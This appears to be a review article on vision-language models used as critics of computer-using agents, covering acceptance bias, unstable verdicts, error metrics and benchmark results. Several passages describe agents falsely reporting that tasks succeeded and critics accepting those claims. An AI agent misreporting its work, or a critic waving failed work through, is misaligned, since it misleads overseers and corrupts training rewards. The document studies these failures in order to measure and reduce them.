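# Acceptance bias and unstable verdicts in vision-language models that judge agent actions

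## What a vision-language critic does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking and typing on a computer or moving a robot arm. Since about 2024, researchers have often used vision-language models to judge whether the agent completed its task. These are general-purpose models that read images and text and reply in text. A model in this role is called a critic, though papers also use the words judge, verifier, auditor and reward model. The simplest way to make a critic is to write instructions for an off-the-shelf model without training it further. A critic made this way is called an in-context critic.

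Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *OS-Oracle*, a December paper on critics for computer-using agents, that vision-language critics "exhibit strong acceptance bias and can produce unstable judgments". Acceptance bias, which other authors call agreement bias or leniency bias, means that a critic accepts failed work more readily than it rejects good work. An unstable critic changes its verdict when asked the same question again or in slightly different words.

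### One purchase, from instruction to verdict

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest desk lamp in an online shop. The agent receives a screenshot of the front page and types "desk lamp" into the search box. Without sorting the results by price, it clicks the first lamp, buys it for $24 and announces that the task is complete. There was an $11 lamp on the second page. The attempt is a false success, which means that it failed but the agent declared it complete.

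The record of the attempt is called a trajectory. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a test set for critics of desktop agents, defines it as a sequence that starts with the user's instruction $q$. Each step $i$ adds a screenshot $o_i$, the agent's written reasoning $r_i$ and its action $a_i$. The sequence ends with a screenshot $o_n$ of the final state.

Some critics receive only part of the agent's record. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) leaves out the agent's reasoning and gives the critic every screenshot with the action that followed it. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2024) mostly supplies the last screenshot and the list of actions, because earlier screenshots brought no gain in preliminary tests. In the lamp example, a critic given this second kind of input would see a correct-looking order confirmation, and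 its only hint of an error would be the lack of a sorting step in the action list.

Around the trajectory goes a prompt. The one that Andrade and colleagues used tells the model that its job is to supervise an assistant, lists the actions open to that assistant, and warns against presuming the work right or wrong. Then come the criteria. The model must write out its reasoning, choose between success, partial success and failure, and add feedback for the agent. Only "success" counts as acceptance. In symbols, with $C$ for the prompt and $\tau$ for the trajectory as the critic receives it,

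$$\hat{r} = h(y), \qquad y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C)$$

The model samples a text $y$ from a probability distribution, and a small function $h$, often just a search for the label, converts the text into a verdict $\hat{r}$ of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A second sample can therefore produce a different verdict. Developers can reduce the randomness, but changing the wording of $C$ still changes the distribution.

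The right verdict on the lamp is 0. Andrade and colleagues describe a critic getting a very similar case wrong. The task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart. The critic judged this a success, although the agent had not filtered or sorted the results or checked out.

### Three jobs for a critic

A developer can call the critic before the agent acts. For example, when the agent proposes to click the first lamp, the critic judges whether that is a good idea. In the version that Wu and colleagues study, the critic receives the goal, the history so far, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It returns a reason and a yes-or-no judgment. It does not receive a screenshot of the click's result.

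It is also less obvious what "correct" means for one step than for a whole purchase. The Youtu-Agent Team counts an action as correct if it raises the probability that the whole task succeeds:

$$p(\text{success} \mid o_{i+1}, a_i) > p(\text{success} \mid o_i)$$

By that standard, opening the page of the $24 lamp is hard to classify, because the agent could still look at the price, go back and sort the list. Paying for the lamp is plainly wrong. The team left most harmless but useless actions out of its labels, partly because annotators could not identify them reliably.

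Judging a finished trajectory is the more common task, and most published error rates refer to it. The critic gets the record and accepts or rejects it. Developers use these verdicts to score agents, select successful attempts as training examples, or provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

The critic's remaining job is to give feedback while the agent is still working. In one set-up that Andrade and colleagues tested, the critic steps in when the agent says it has finished. If the critic rejects the work, it writes advice, such as "sort the results by price first", which the agent reads before continuing. If the critic accepts, the run ends, so a wrong acceptance leaves the agent without the advice it needed.

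### Why use a critic at all

An alternative is a scripted checker, a program written for one task that inspects the environment after the agent finishes. For the lamp task, the checker would look up the cheapest lamp in the shop's database and compare it with the item ordered. This works well for one task, but WebArena, a widely used set of simulated websites, has 812 tasks, and each needed its own handwritten test. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 100 functions to reset and check 205 tasks in *AgentStudio*, a toolkit for building and testing computer agents, but concluded that nobody could cover the variety of computer work this way. A checker also needs access to the system's internal data, which a real shop would be unlikely to give an outsider.

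Scripts also make mistakes. They usually check only part of the final state, so an agent asked to buy the cheapest lamp will pass if it buys the first one listed and that happens to be the cheapest, as Andrade and colleagues point out. Scripts also sometimes fail an agent that reaches the goal by a route the programmer did not foresee. Partly for this reason, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) went back to expert reviewers for the labels in *AgentRewardBench*.

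Human reviewers can handle both cases, but they are slow and expensive. A developer training an agent on its own attempts may need thousands of verdicts, and new ones whenever the agent changes. An in-context critic accepts any plain-language instruction and any screenshot, and it costs only as much as running the model. Whether its verdicts are good enough has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how one counts errors.

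### Counting the errors

Take 100 finished trajectories. According to the reference labels, which come from human reviewers or scripted checkers, 40 succeeded and 60 failed. The critic's verdicts, in an invented but not outlandish example, fall out like this:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 38 (TP) | 2 (FN) | 40 |
| Task failed | 30 (FP) | 30 (TN) | 60 |
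| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The letters stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. For trajectory $i$, $\hat{r}_i$ is the critic's verdict, $r_i^*$ is the true outcome, and $d_i = \hat{r}_i - r_i^*$ is the difference between them. The difference is +1 for a wrong acceptance, −1 for a wrong rejection and 0 for a correct verdict.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
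| Success recall (true positive rate) | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 38/40 = 95% |
| Failure recall (true negative rate, specificity) | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | 30/60 = 50% |
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/n$ | 68/100 = 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two recalls | 72.5% |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 38/68 = 56% |
| Bias | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = (FP-FN)/n$ | +28 points |
| Distance skewness | $1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} \lvert d_i - d_j\rvert}{\sum_{ij} \lvert d_i + d_j\rvert}$ | about 0.25 |

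(That the critic accepts 68 trajectories and is also right about 68 is a coincidence.)

This critic recognises nearly every success, so it looks good when judged by success recall alone. But it also accepts half of the failures, which make up 30 of the 68 trajectories it accepts, or 44%. Its rejections are much more trustworthy, with 30 of the 32 correct.

Accuracy is the figure that people quote most easily, and it is a slippery one. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, then

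$$\text{accuracy} = s \cdot \text{success recall} + (1-s) \cdot \text{failure recall}$$

so the figure moves with the agent even when the critic stays the same. Give this critic, with its recalls of 95% and 50%, a better agent that succeeds 80 times in 100, and accuracy rises to 86%. Give it an agent that succeeds 10 times in 100 and accuracy drops to about 55%, while 83% of the accepted work is now failed work. Balanced accuracy stays at 72.5% throughout, which is its advantage. Its weakness is that it conceals the direction of the errors. A harsh critic with a success recall of 50% and a failure recall of 95% would also score 72.5%.

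Bias shows the direction of the errors. It equals the share of trajectories that the critic accepts minus the share that succeeded, here 68% minus 40%. Anyone who used this critic to grade the agent would overstate its success rate by 28 points. But bias also depends on the mix of successes and failures. If a critic judges 80% of successes and 80% of failures correctly, and the agent fails 90 times in 100, the critic wrongly accepts 18 trajectories and wrongly rejects 2. Its bias is +16 points, even though it is equally accurate on successes and failures. A positive bias alone therefore does not establish acceptance bias in the sense used here, which requires comparing the critic's recall on successes with its recall on failures.

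Distance skewness, which Andrade and colleagues report next to bias, measures how lopsided the errors are. It takes every pair of trajectories and compares the difference of their $d$ values with the sum. When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent, the two totals match and the skewness is 0. When the errors all point the same way, the sums grow and the differences shrink. In the example the differences add up to 4,592 and the sums to 6,160, so the skewness is 1 − 0.745, or about 0.25. For plain yes-or-no verdicts the formula reduces to

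$$\text{dSkew} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b-2ab}$$

with $a$ for the share of all trajectories that the critic wrongly accepts (0.30) and $b$ for the share it wrongly rejects (0.02). Because of the square, the result is never negative. A harsh critic can have the same skewness as a lenient one, and only the sign of the bias tells them apart.

Which error does more damage depends on how the verdicts are used. Pan and colleagues used them to decide whether an agent should retry a task, and their preliminary impression was that wrong rejections did more damage. A wrong rejection makes the agent redo a task it had already completed, and the second attempt nearly always fails. After a wrong acceptance, the agent only misses a chance to retry. When verdicts are used to collect training examples, wrong acceptances do more damage because each one adds a failed attempt to the collection, while a wrong rejection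 only makes the collection smaller.

### A lean is not a wobble

The results in the tables above come from asking the critic once per trajectory, so they don't measure the stability of its verdicts. The flip rate measures stability as the share of verdicts that change when the critic runs again or when its input changes slightly.

Two different critics could have produced the example. The first gives the same verdicts on every run, so its flip rate is zero. It always accepts the same 30 failures, perhaps because it never checks whether the agent sorted by price. The second accepts any failed trajectory with a probability of 50% and any successful one with a probability of 95%. On average it produces the same table, but about 34 of the 100 verdicts would differ between two runs (half of the 60 failures and roughly 4 of the 40 successes). Both critics have the same acceptance bias, but a repeat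 run would reveal a problem only with the second, and the first would look reliable.

The two faults can also occur separately. A critic that accepts everything is maximally biased but never changes its verdict. If a critic instead decides by tossing a fair coin, over equal numbers of successes and failures, it has no bias, but half of its verdicts flip. The sentence from Wu and colleagues therefore contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

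### The first measurements, in 2024

In early work, Pan and colleagues prompted GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, to judge trajectories directly. They also built a two-part critic, in which one model describes the screenshot and a text-only model reasons about the description. On WebArena, GPT-4V agreed with the scripted checkers on 80.6% of tasks, and the best two-part version on 82.1%. On Android phone tasks, the best version agreed with human judgments 92.9% of the time. Using the critic's verdicts, the retrying agent on WebArena improved its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms.

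The WebArena accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem because the agent solved only about 15% of its tasks. A critic that rejected everything would have agreed with the checkers about 85% of the time, yet it would be useless for picking out successes, which the real critics could do to some extent. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the two recalls.

CriticBench, the part of AgentStudio that deals with critics, followed in the same year. Zheng and colleagues collected 350 trajectories from web, desktop and phone tasks and asked five models whether each had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was only 71.4% accurate. Surprisingly, given later results, four of the five models had lower recall than precision, which means they wrongly rejected more trajectories than they wrongly accepted. The published figures imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised about 64% of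 the successes and 79% of the failures, and GPT-4o about 61% and 77%. Only the small open model Qwen-VL-Chat wrongly accepted more trajectories than it wrongly rejected, recognising 70% of the successes and 26% of the failures.

How Zheng and colleagues obtained their failures may explain part of this. Most of the human recordings they started from were successful, so they made failed ones by cutting successful ones short. A purchase that stops at the search results is visibly unfinished, so it is probably much easier to reject than a completed purchase of the wrong lamp, where every screen looks normal and the agent reports success at the end. CriticBench's results are therefore weak evidence about false successes, in either direction.

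### Where the claim comes from

The related-work section of *OS-Oracle* cites two works for its sentence about acceptance bias and unstable judgments, numbers 21 and 24 in its bibliography. Number 21 is *CUARewardBench*. The text refers to number 24 as AgentRewardBench and describes it as limited to the web, which fits the benchmark by Lù and colleagues. But the bibliography entry is for *Agent-RewardBench*, a different work by Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) whose name differs only by a hyphen. Andrade and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake, since they cite Men and colleagues for a comparison of scripts with human labels that Lù and colleagues carried out.

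The difference matters because Men and colleagues never asked a model to accept or reject anything. They showed it two candidate answers to the same step, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. The test used 1,136 pairs from settings including web pages, driving, Minecraft and travel planning. The models did poorly: the best average score was 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%. But a critic that rates both answers far too highly can still prefer the right one, so this kind of test cannot reveal acceptance bias. It also reveals little about instability. Each model was given every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and the published score averages the two results, so a model that changed its choice with the order earned half a point. If number 24 is this paper, it supports the general claim that models are weak critics, but little that is more specific. The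 evidence for acceptance bias has to come from the benchmarks that compare verdicts on single trajectories with human labels, which are *CUARewardBench* and the AgentRewardBench of Lù and colleagues.

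## The first tests against human reviewers: AgentRewardBench and CUARewardBench

Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench in April 2025. They collected 1,302 trajectories by running four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) as web agents on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. These were WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use simulated websites; WorkArena and WorkArena++, which consist of office tasks; and AssistantBench, which has agents use the open web. They did not run Llama 3.3 on VisualWebArena because the model cannot read images.

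Experts went through each trajectory step by step and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated itself without making progress. Twelve critics then judged the same trajectories. Nine were plain in-context critics, which received the goal, every action, the agent's written reasoning, and either the last screenshot or the last page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on the page. The other three came from earlier projects, two from Pan and colleagues and one from NNetNav, a method for training web agents.

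The table gives precision and success recall, in percent, on the 1,106 trajectories that Lù and colleagues set aside for testing. "Text" stands for the accessibility tree and "image" for the screenshot. The counts in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Critic | All | AssistantBench | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 70 / 83 | 78 / 88 | 63 / 86 | 70 / 89 | 95 / 95 | 63 / 56 |
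| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image | 69 / 76 | 71 / 63 | 65 / 75 | 69 / 89 | 85 / 78 | 67 / 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 69 / 82 | 88 / 88 | 61 / 77 | 69 / 89 | 85 / 92 | 67 / 63 |
| GPT-4o, image | 68 / 80 | 78 / 88 | 61 / 82 | 70 / 90 | 94 / 81 | 60 / 54 |
| Pan and colleagues, captions | 68 / 72 | 83 / 63 | 56 / 71 | 69 / 83 | 100 / 81 | 67 / 42 |
| Llama 3.3, text | 68 / 79 | 75 / 75 | 60 / 75 | 68 / 87 | 94 / 89 | 63 / 62 |
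| Pan and colleagues, vision | 68 / 72 | 83 / 63 | 61 / 80 | 68 / 84 | 96 / 73 | 59 / 31 |
| GPT-4o mini, image | 65 / 78 | 80 / 100 | 57 / 73 | 67 / 87 | 90 / 76 | 55 / 65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image | 65 / 86 | 70 / 88 | 59 / 87 | 63 / 92 | 94 / 81 | 64 / 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 64 / 90 | 73 / 100 | 59 / 89 | 64 / 94 | 87 / 92 | 60 / 79 |
| GPT-4o mini, text | 62 / 86 | 80 / 100 | 58 / 84 | 64 / 91 | 84 / 87 | 49 / 77 |
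| NNetNav | 53 / 82 | 21 / 63 | 55 / 70 | 54 / 91 | 77 / 92 | 43 / 79 |
| Scripted checkers | 84 / 56 | 25 / 13 | 85 / 58 | 79 / 54 | 100 / 92 | 83 / 39 |
| Successes (experts) | 295 of 1,106 | 8 of 108 | 79 of 276 | 119 of 310 | 37 of 64 | 52 of 348 |

None of the twelve critics got above 70% precision overall, so at least three in ten of the trajectories each one accepted had failed. The most precise, GPT-4o with text input, accepted 351 trajectories, and 106 of them were failures. NNetNav's critic accepted nearly as many failures as successes.

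The ranking of the critics also changes from one benchmark to the next. The captioning critic from Pan and colleagues has the highest precision on WorkArena and ties for the highest on WorkArena++, but ranks eleventh of twelve on VisualWebArena. Some of this variation is noise, especially on AssistantBench, where a single success moves recall by 12.5 points. Still, a developer who chose a critic for its score on one kind of website could easily end up with a poor one for another.

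### Low precision is not yet acceptance bias

Only 27% of the test trajectories had succeeded, which lowers any critic's precision. The GPT-4o critic with text input recognised 83% of the successes and 87% of the failures (the second figure is calculated from the published results), so it has no acceptance bias by the definition used here. Only four of the twelve critics recognised successes better than failures overall: both versions of Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o mini with text input, and NNetNav.

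The overall figures combine opposite results from different benchmarks, though. On WebArena, all twelve critics were better at recognising successes (83–94%) than failures (52–76%). On WorkArena++, all twelve were better at recognising failures, and the GPT-4o critic with text input recognised 94% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. One plausible reason is that agents often got visibly stuck in WorkArena++'s long office tasks, whereas failed WebArena attempts more often ended on a normal-looking page with a confident answer. Lù and colleagues did not test this explanation. The study supports acceptance bias on some kinds of task, but not as a fixed trait of the models.

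The errors also vary with the agent. The same GPT-4o critic overstated the success rate of the Qwen agent by 9 points and that of the Llama agent by half a point. On WebArena, it ranked the Qwen agent slightly above the GPT-4o agent, although the experts put the GPT-4o agent 9 points ahead. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that the error rates of every judge tested on coding and customer-service agents depended on the agent, even after allowing for differences between tasks. A critic that is accurate on one agent may therefore need to be checked again on another.

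Giving the critic a screenshot did not fix any of these problems. In AgentRewardBench, all four models tested with each kind of input had higher success recall with the text outline than with the screenshot, and precision differed by at most three points. GPT-4o mini did worse with both inputs together than with the screenshot alone, apparently because the extra material interfered with its judgment.

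### What the critics overlooked

Lù and colleagues examined the GPT-4o critic's mistakes and describe four kinds. In two of them, the critic relies on the agent's false account of its own work. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent's reasoning wrongly placed that product in the requested position, and the critic, which had no screenshot, repeated this as fact. In another case, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the critic accepted this claim.

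The critic also missed parts of the instruction. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box found the right box but never paid, and the critic wrote that the agent had purchased it. In the last kind of error, the critic misunderstood the agent's actions. One agent found the driving time the user had asked for, then reported the task as impossible. The critic saw the driving time on the screen and did not object to the report.

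The same critic erred in the opposite direction on side effects, flagging them in more than 800 of the 1,106 trajectories, while the experts found them in 72. The direction of a critic's bias can therefore depend on the question it is asked.

AgentRewardBench provides no evidence about unstable judgments. Lù and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they compare text and image input only by total scores, which don't show how many individual verdicts changed. If the citation in *OS-Oracle*'s sentence about acceptance bias and instability is meant to refer to this study, the study supports only the claim about bias, and only partly.

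The scores from the 2025 models are now out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a November paper on fast decision models, tested newer language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, on AgentRewardBench with text input. Their precision was 77–89% and their success recall 35–65%. These critics missed at least a third of the successes, so they err mostly towards rejection. They saw no screenshots, so the results don't show how current vision-language critics would do on the same trajectories. The 2025 judging prompt is still in use, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adapted it to test newer models as critics of phone agents.

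### When the script is wrong

The table's second-to-last row shows how the benchmarks' own scripted checkers compared with the experts. The checkers' precision was 84%, well above any critic's, but they recognised only 56% of the successes. For example, in one WebArena task the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the script accepts only "Acadia National Park" as the entire answer.

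Because of such errors, the scripts gave the Claude agent a success rate of 31% on WebArena, while the experts gave it 55%. The gap for the Qwen agent was only 4 points, so the scripts ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The GPT-4o critic produced the same reversal through overly generous verdicts.

This matters for every study that measures critics against scripts, as Pan and colleagues did on WebArena. The published figures imply that the WebArena scripts marked 229 of the 310 attempts as failures, and that the experts considered 55 of those 229 successful. A critic that agreed with the experts on every trajectory would therefore appear to accept 24% of failed work when scored against the scripts. It would look as lenient as the GPT-4o critic with text input, which accepted 24% of failures when scored against the experts.

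The 24% does not apply to WebArena as a whole, because Lù and colleagues sampled a similar number of tasks for each site and type of script, regardless of how common the type was. Scripts also make the opposite mistake, and the experts judged that about one in six of the trajectories the scripts passed had failed. But when a critic accepts a trajectory that a script has failed, someone has to check the trajectory before counting the disagreement as the critic's mistake.

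Which agent ranks higher can depend on the source of the labels, according to an analysis by Huang (2026) that Li summarises. The analysis covered AgentRewardBench and two other agent benchmarks, and most of the close rankings on them were too uncertain to settle.

### Desktop agents and two different prompts

Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team published *CUARewardBench* in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The benchmark also relies on human labels rather than scripts, as does the later OSReward. The team had annotators relabel existing trajectories on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks with its own scripts. An attempt counted as successful if the computer ended up in the state the user had asked for, without harmful changes that somebody would have to undo.

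The benchmark contains 272 trajectories, 139 successful and 133 failed. They cover ten software categories, from spreadsheets and email to image editing and tasks that span several programs. They come from seven agent designs with success rates between 26% and 51% on OSWorld. The benchmark leaves out tasks that no agent had solved and tasks that nearly all had solved, so it has few easy cases.

A separate test covers 346 single steps, 182 good and 164 bad. Annotators picked good actions that were important but not obvious, and bad ones that did real damage while looking reasonable, so a critic that judges steps by appearance will do badly.

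Seven open models served as critics: four general-purpose models (three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and GLM-4.5V), two with extra training as computer agents, and one trained as a critic. The team borrowed two prompts for judging whole trajectories. The prompt from ZeroGUI, a project on training agents without human labels, has the model describe what success would look like, go through the screenshots, and score the final state as 1 or 0. The prompt from SEAgent, a self-training computer agent, also has the model list redundant steps, identify the first error, and give a better action at that point. It includes an instruction to count a missing confirmation screen as an error.

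Whether the critics were better at recognising successes or failures depended largely on the prompt. All six models tested with the ZeroGUI prompt recognised successes better, while six of the seven tested with the SEAgent prompt recognised failures better. GLM-4.5V, the best model, recognised 93% of successes and 71% of failures with the ZeroGUI prompt, and 77% and 84% with the SEAgent prompt. The SEAgent prompt makes critics look for faults, so they find more of them, including in good work. The bias that *OS-Oracle* ascribes to vision-language critics therefore comes partly from the instructions, at least for judgements of whole trajectories.

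The bias towards acceptance was stronger for single steps, and harder to remove. The team reused the SEAgent prompt and added a simplified prompt from the OpenCUA agent project. The simplified prompt shows the critic the screen before and after the action, but nothing that happened later. With the OpenCUA prompt, GLM-4.5V accepted 89% of the good actions and 55% of the bad ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted about two-thirds of the bad actions with either prompt. The SEAgent prompt brought GLM-4.5V close to balance, at 66% and 68%, but that is not much better than guessing.

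GLM-4.5V's precision on whole trajectories, 83% with the SEAgent prompt, is not a clear advance on the 70% of the best critic in AgentRewardBench, because half of the desktop trajectories had succeeded, against 27% of the web ones. With the same recall on successes and on failures, GLM-4.5V's precision on the web mix would be about 63%.

The team sorted 53 of this critic's errors by cause. In 19, the critic had the facts right but reasoned incorrectly from them. For example, it confirmed that an agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, then reversed that conclusion. In 16, it misread the screen, as when it failed to notice that an agent crossing out a line of text had missed the last few characters. Most of the rest came from misreading actions or not knowing the software. One came from missing evidence, because no screenshot showed the size of a file that the agent had to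 compress.

Unlike *AgentRewardBench*, *CUARewardBench* includes a repeated run. The team ran GLM-4.5V twice with the SEAgent prompt and reported the pair as a voting experiment. The scores imply that the two verdicts differed on 40 of the 272 trajectories (15%) and on about the same share of the single steps. The verdicts differed more often on successful trajectories (26 of 139) than on failed ones (14 of 133). This is direct evidence for the "unstable judgments" in *OS-Oracle*, though it comes from only one model and one pair of runs.

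### The Unanimous Prompt Ensemble

The Youtu-Agent Team's remedy combines critics with opposite biases. A verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against the critic's bias, as when a fault-finding critic accepts a trajectory or a lenient one rejects it. The Unanimous Prompt Ensemble therefore runs three critics on each trajectory: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the SEAgent prompt, GLM-4.5V with the SEAgent prompt, and GLM-4.5V with the ZeroGUI prompt. It accepts or rejects the trajectory only if all three agree, and otherwise gives no verdict. For single steps, the OpenCUA prompt replaces the ZeroGUI prompt.

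The team measures the result by precision and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of rejected cases that were really failures, or TN/(TN+FN). All figures except the counts are percentages.

| Task | Critic | Precision | NPV | Success recall | Failure recall | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, SEAgent | 80.0 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 0 |
| | GLM-4.5V, SEAgent | 82.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 | 0 |
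| | GLM-4.5V, ZeroGUI | 76.8 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 70.7 | 0 |
| | Ensemble | 89.8 | 93.3 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 94 of 272 |
| Steps | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, SEAgent | 65.3 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 59.8 | 0 |
| | GLM-4.5V, SEAgent | 69.5 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 0 |
| | GLM-4.5V, OpenCUA | 64.0 | 78.5 | 89.0 | 44.5 | 0 |
| | Ensemble | 81.7 | 85.1 | 48.9 | 24.4 | 190 of 346 |

In the ICML version of *CUARewardBench* the ensemble's figures are slightly different: 88.0% precision and 95.3% NPV for trajectories, 83.1% and 86.2% for steps.

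In the October figures, the ensemble wrongly accepted 9 failed trajectories, while GLM-4.5V alone accepted 22 with the SEAgent prompt and 39 with the ZeroGUI prompt. The third, lenient critic mainly reduced wrong rejections. When only the two SEAgent critics had to agree, precision was already 90.1%, but 18 of the rejected trajectories were successes. Requiring the third critic to reject as well cut that number to 6.

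However, the ensemble did not accept 60 of the 139 successes, or 43%. It rejected 6 of them and gave no verdict on the other 54. The distinction hardly matters to a developer collecting training examples, who would lose both groups. GLM-4.5V alone missed 32 successes with the SEAgent prompt and 10 with the ZeroGUI prompt, using one model call instead of the ensemble's three. An ordinary majority vote among the same three critics missed 19, with a precision of 81.6%.

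The team considers the trade-off worthwhile because a developer can always generate more attempts, while wrong rewards damage training. That reasoning holds if the successful attempts that are discarded resemble the ones that are kept. If the critics disagree mostly about difficult or unusual tasks, the training set will have too few of them. The team lists this as an open question because it has not yet tried the ensemble in training. It also chose the three critics after seeing their results on the same 272 trajectories, so the reported figures are probably slightly too high.

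The drawbacks of requiring unanimity are far greater for single steps. The ensemble gave no verdict on 55% of them. It correctly rejected only 40 of the 164 bad actions, so an agent that relied on it for warnings would get either no verdict or an approval for about three-quarters of bad actions.

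## The agreement bias study: models judging finished web and desktop runs

Lù and colleagues found acceptance bias on some websites but not on others, and the Youtu-Agent Team could reverse it with a different prompt. Andrade and colleagues make a broader claim in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, released in July 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that vision-language models approve too much of what agents do, largely regardless of the model or prompt. They call this agreement bias.

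### Stronger agents and repaired checkers

The study's evidence on finished runs comes from about 1,300 trajectories. Most come from VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks often combine a written request with a picture. The agent there ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and succeeded 47% of the time. The rest come from OSWorld, where UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialized for operating computers, succeeded 22% of the time.

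Andrade and colleagues wanted capable agents and working websites because weak agents and broken websites can produce failures that are too easy to catch. In the original VisualWebArena, agents often could not select an option from a drop-down menu by clicking on it. An agent trying to sort products by price could keep clicking until it ran out of steps, and a critic could easily reject that run. The team fixed the menus and several similar faults.

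It also repaired the scripted checkers that supply the labels. Some scripts had the wrong price or product on file. Others required a step missing from the instruction, such as finishing on the product's page, so the team added the step to the instruction. A few could pass agents that had done nothing. For instance, if no forum matched the user's description, the script checked only that the agent had not subscribed to a new one. Measured against the human labels in AgentRewardBench, the original VisualWebArena scripts recognised 58% of successes and 96% of failures, while the repaired scripts recognised 92% of successes and 100% of failures.

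The scripts' remaining strictness can't explain much of the results below. If the scripts still fail 8% of good runs, then about 8% of the runs labeled as failures on VisualWebArena are successes, and a perfect critic would show a failure recall of 92%. The repairs and the comparison with human labels did not cover OSWorld, so its labels are less certain.

### Every model leaned the same way

Andrade and colleagues tested twelve models with their three-label prompt (success, partial success or failure). They tested two of the models both with and without thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, for a total of fourteen critics. The table gives success recall and failure recall, in percent, for nine of these critics. The combined figures for both benchmarks are plain averages, and the bias is in percentage points.

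| Critic | Both | VisualWebArena | OSWorld | Bias, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 / 34 | 91 / 26 | 100 / 42 | +41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 / 40 | 94 / 31 | 99 / 49 | +37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 / 44 | 85 / 42 | 100 / 46 | +33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 / 51 | 86 / 47 | 100 / 56 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 55 | 90 / 47 | 97 / 63 | +27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 92 / 64 | 90 / 55 | 95 / 73 | +21 |
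| GPT-4.1 | 90 / 64 | 88 / 52 | 93 / 76 | +19 |
| o4-mini, thinking | 88 / 71 | 89 / 59 | 87 / 83 | +11 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 86 / 78 | 83 / 71 | 90 / 86 | +8 |

All fourteen critics, including the five not shown, recognised successes better than failures on every benchmark they judged. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted two-thirds of the failed runs overall and three-quarters of those on VisualWebArena. (The paper's text puts the lowest failure recall at 50%, but four models in its own table fall below that.)

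From Flash-Lite to GPT-5, failure recall rises by 44 points and success recall drops by 10, which raises balanced accuracy from 65% to 82%. Stronger models are therefore somewhat stricter, but mostly they are better at telling good runs from bad ones.

Part of the measured bias comes from the mix of successful and failed runs. On OSWorld, where 78% of runs failed, a critic that judged 88% of successes and 88% of failures correctly would show a bias of +7 points, so GPT-5's +9 there is weak evidence that it leans toward acceptance. On VisualWebArena, where successes and failures are nearly even, the mix accounts for only about 1 of GPT-5's 8 points, so even GPT-5, the best critic in the study, leaned toward acceptance on the web tasks.

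These are models from 2025. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, a benchmark with newer critics, still found that they err towards leniency.

### Failures that look like successes

The failure recalls in the table are far lower than most of those in AgentRewardBench. Better critics can't explain the gap, because Andrade and colleagues' own Gemini 2.5 Flash critic also rejected a larger share of failures on the VisualWebArena part of that benchmark. Its precision there was 73%, and 29% of the runs had succeeded, so it must have rejected at least 85% of the failures, whatever its success recall. On the team's own VisualWebArena runs, the same critic rejected 47% of the failures.

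The runs differ, and two analyses in the appendix help to show how. One varies the agent. As a critic on VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a larger share of the better agent's runs, both failed and successful. It wrongly accepted 53% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures, compared with 37% for two weaker agents, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o and succeeded about a third of the time. Its success recall was also higher for the Gemini 2.5 agent, at 90% compared with 80–84%.

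Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as the critic, wrongly accepted 58% of the GPT-4o agent's failures and 72% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's. Because this matches the pattern for Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-preference is a less likely explanation than the failures themselves, which look more like successes when the agent is better. A better agent finds the right shop and a suitable product, but goes wrong on one condition.

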